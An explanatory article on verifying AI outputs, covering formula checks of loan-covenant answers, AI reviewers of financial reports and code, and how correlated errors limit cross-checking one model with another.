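Software can check an answer more exactly when a written rule determines it. Loan agreements contain covenants, which are financial conditions the borrower must keep meeting. One reads "Total Debt to EBITDA of not more than 3.0 to 1.0", where EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, trained small language models to translate such clauses into formulas. The check has four steps:

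1. The model translates the clause once, here into "debt ≤ 3 × earnings".
2. A solver, a program that works out exactly when a formula holds, inserts the borrower's latest figures.
3. The solver calculates whether the borrower complies, how far earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more the borrower could owe.
4. The software compares these results with another model's answers and flags any that differ by more than a small tolerance.

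Suppose a loan agreement limits a borrower's debt to 3 times its earnings. A borrower with $290 million of debt and $100 million of earnings has a ratio of 2.9, so it complies. Its earnings could fall by 3.3%, or its debt could rise by $10 million, without breaching the limit. If an AI report says that earnings could fall by 10%, the software flags the error.

Hall and Eiers tested the method on 2,527 questions about 143 covenants from US company filings. It caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the wrong answers from seven models and flagged 4.3% to 5.7% of the right ones. Those ranges are narrow, but how far an analyst can trust a flag depends heavily on the model under review. These figures, calculated from the published rates, compare the least and most accurate models:

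| Per 1,000 answers | Mistral-7B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 759 | 30 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 757 | 29 |
| Right answers flagged | 13 | 55 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 34% |

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. The check is still useful because an analyst has to review only 84 of 1,000 answers, and only about one of the other 916 is wrong.

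If missing figures could change the result, the solver returns "undetermined". If a formula can't answer a question at all, the software flags the answer for review. Because a formula can also be wrong, Hall and Eiers had two separately trained models translate each clause into a formula and used the solver to test whether the two formulas always give the same result. The formulas agreed for 92% of the clauses, and on those the method flagged at most 0.8% of right answers. The software refers the other clauses to an analyst, with an example of figures or dates on which the formulas disagree.

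The translators sometimes agreed on an incorrect formula. Of the 132 pairs that agreed in the main comparison, 19 differed from the reference, mostly because they mishandled dates on or before the day a limit took effect. The two translators had the same initial training, so they could make the same mistake. Translators built from different model families agreed on only 78% to 79% of clauses, but they answered almost every question about those clauses correctly.

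The test's reference answers are a weak point because Hall and Eiers took them from matching readings by two AI models, not from experts, and one of those models had also supplied the training examples. If both models made the same mistake in reading a clause, the test would count it as correct. Keeping only the clauses on which the models matched also favoured simpler ones. The test gave each financial term as a single amount, whereas a real analyst has to decide what the agreement counts as debt or earnings and whether the borrower's figures are right.

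Much of a financial report can't be checked against such a rule, so a model has to look for errors by reading. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese financial documents with planted errors, such as a growth rate that contradicted a later table. The best model tested, GPT-4o from 2024, had an F1 score of 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. GPT-4o found more of the errors than people did, but 57% to 72% of its objections were mistaken, depending on the type of error, while 15% to 17% of people's were.

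### Agents that review code

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects. The agents reviewed the pull request that introduced each bug, without being told that it contained one. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the rest later.

The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later, counting only its five most serious comments on each request. It averaged 71.9% across the two groups, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier.

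Agents were worst at finding bugs not visible in the changed lines, such as those that depend on another file, an outside library or what happens when the program runs. Agents also missed more bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in requests meant to fix an earlier bug. They were weaker on minor bugs and usability problems. On two large private code collections at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

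The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent just 8% of their steps running code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both explained what the condition was supposed to do.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows from how they chose the bugs, because people had caught half by definition and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. Nobody measured people working with the agent. In an earlier experiment they cite, AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers reported, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

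The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms either. Opus 5 made about six comments per request, and each request had one known bug. The other comments could be trivial, wrong, or about real bugs that nobody has recorded, and a reviewer has to find out which. People were also better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, a judgment that often depends on how a team plans to develop the project.

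### Asking a second model

Many outputs can't be checked against a database or with a formula, so some people ask another chatbot whether the first one is right. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that UK business leaders do this, citing research by the survey company GWI. In the same research, 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

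If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both will be wrong only 0.5% of the time. That works only if their errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and r is the correlation between the errors:

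both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of 0 means that the errors coincide only by chance. In tests of 15 models on true-or-false claims, the average for their written answers was 0.25. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the two models would give these results:

| Overlap between errors | First model's errors that the second exposes | Errors on which both agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
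|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 79 | 21 | 2.4% |
| First model shares all the second's errors | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.25, checking whether their answers agree misses about four times as many errors as you would expect from multiplying their error rates. If the first model shares all the second's errors, the answers they agree on are slightly less reliable than the second model's answers overall.

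Choosing a model from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also tried to read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its text. With one method, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

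Adding further models brings little extra independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the number of independent votes they were worth was:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent votes would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. That objection applies less to mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems.

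Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly does not show that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each case, and concluded that a model's consistency can't serve as a confidence score by itself. It can be more useful to ask the model the opposite question as well. If it labels both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, one label must be wrong, and software can detect this without knowing the answer. But the test misses the error if the model consistently gets the comparison backwards.

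A second model can find errors that the first misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The study is small, and its automatic scoring could credit a comment that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason.

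In a single review, GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions, so a second model may not make up for people's difficulty with omissions. Reviewing models from other companies also wrongly flagged real features and tools as nonexistent. If two models give different answers about whether a feature or tool exists, a worker can settle the question by checking the current documentation, but nothing prompts that check when the models agree.
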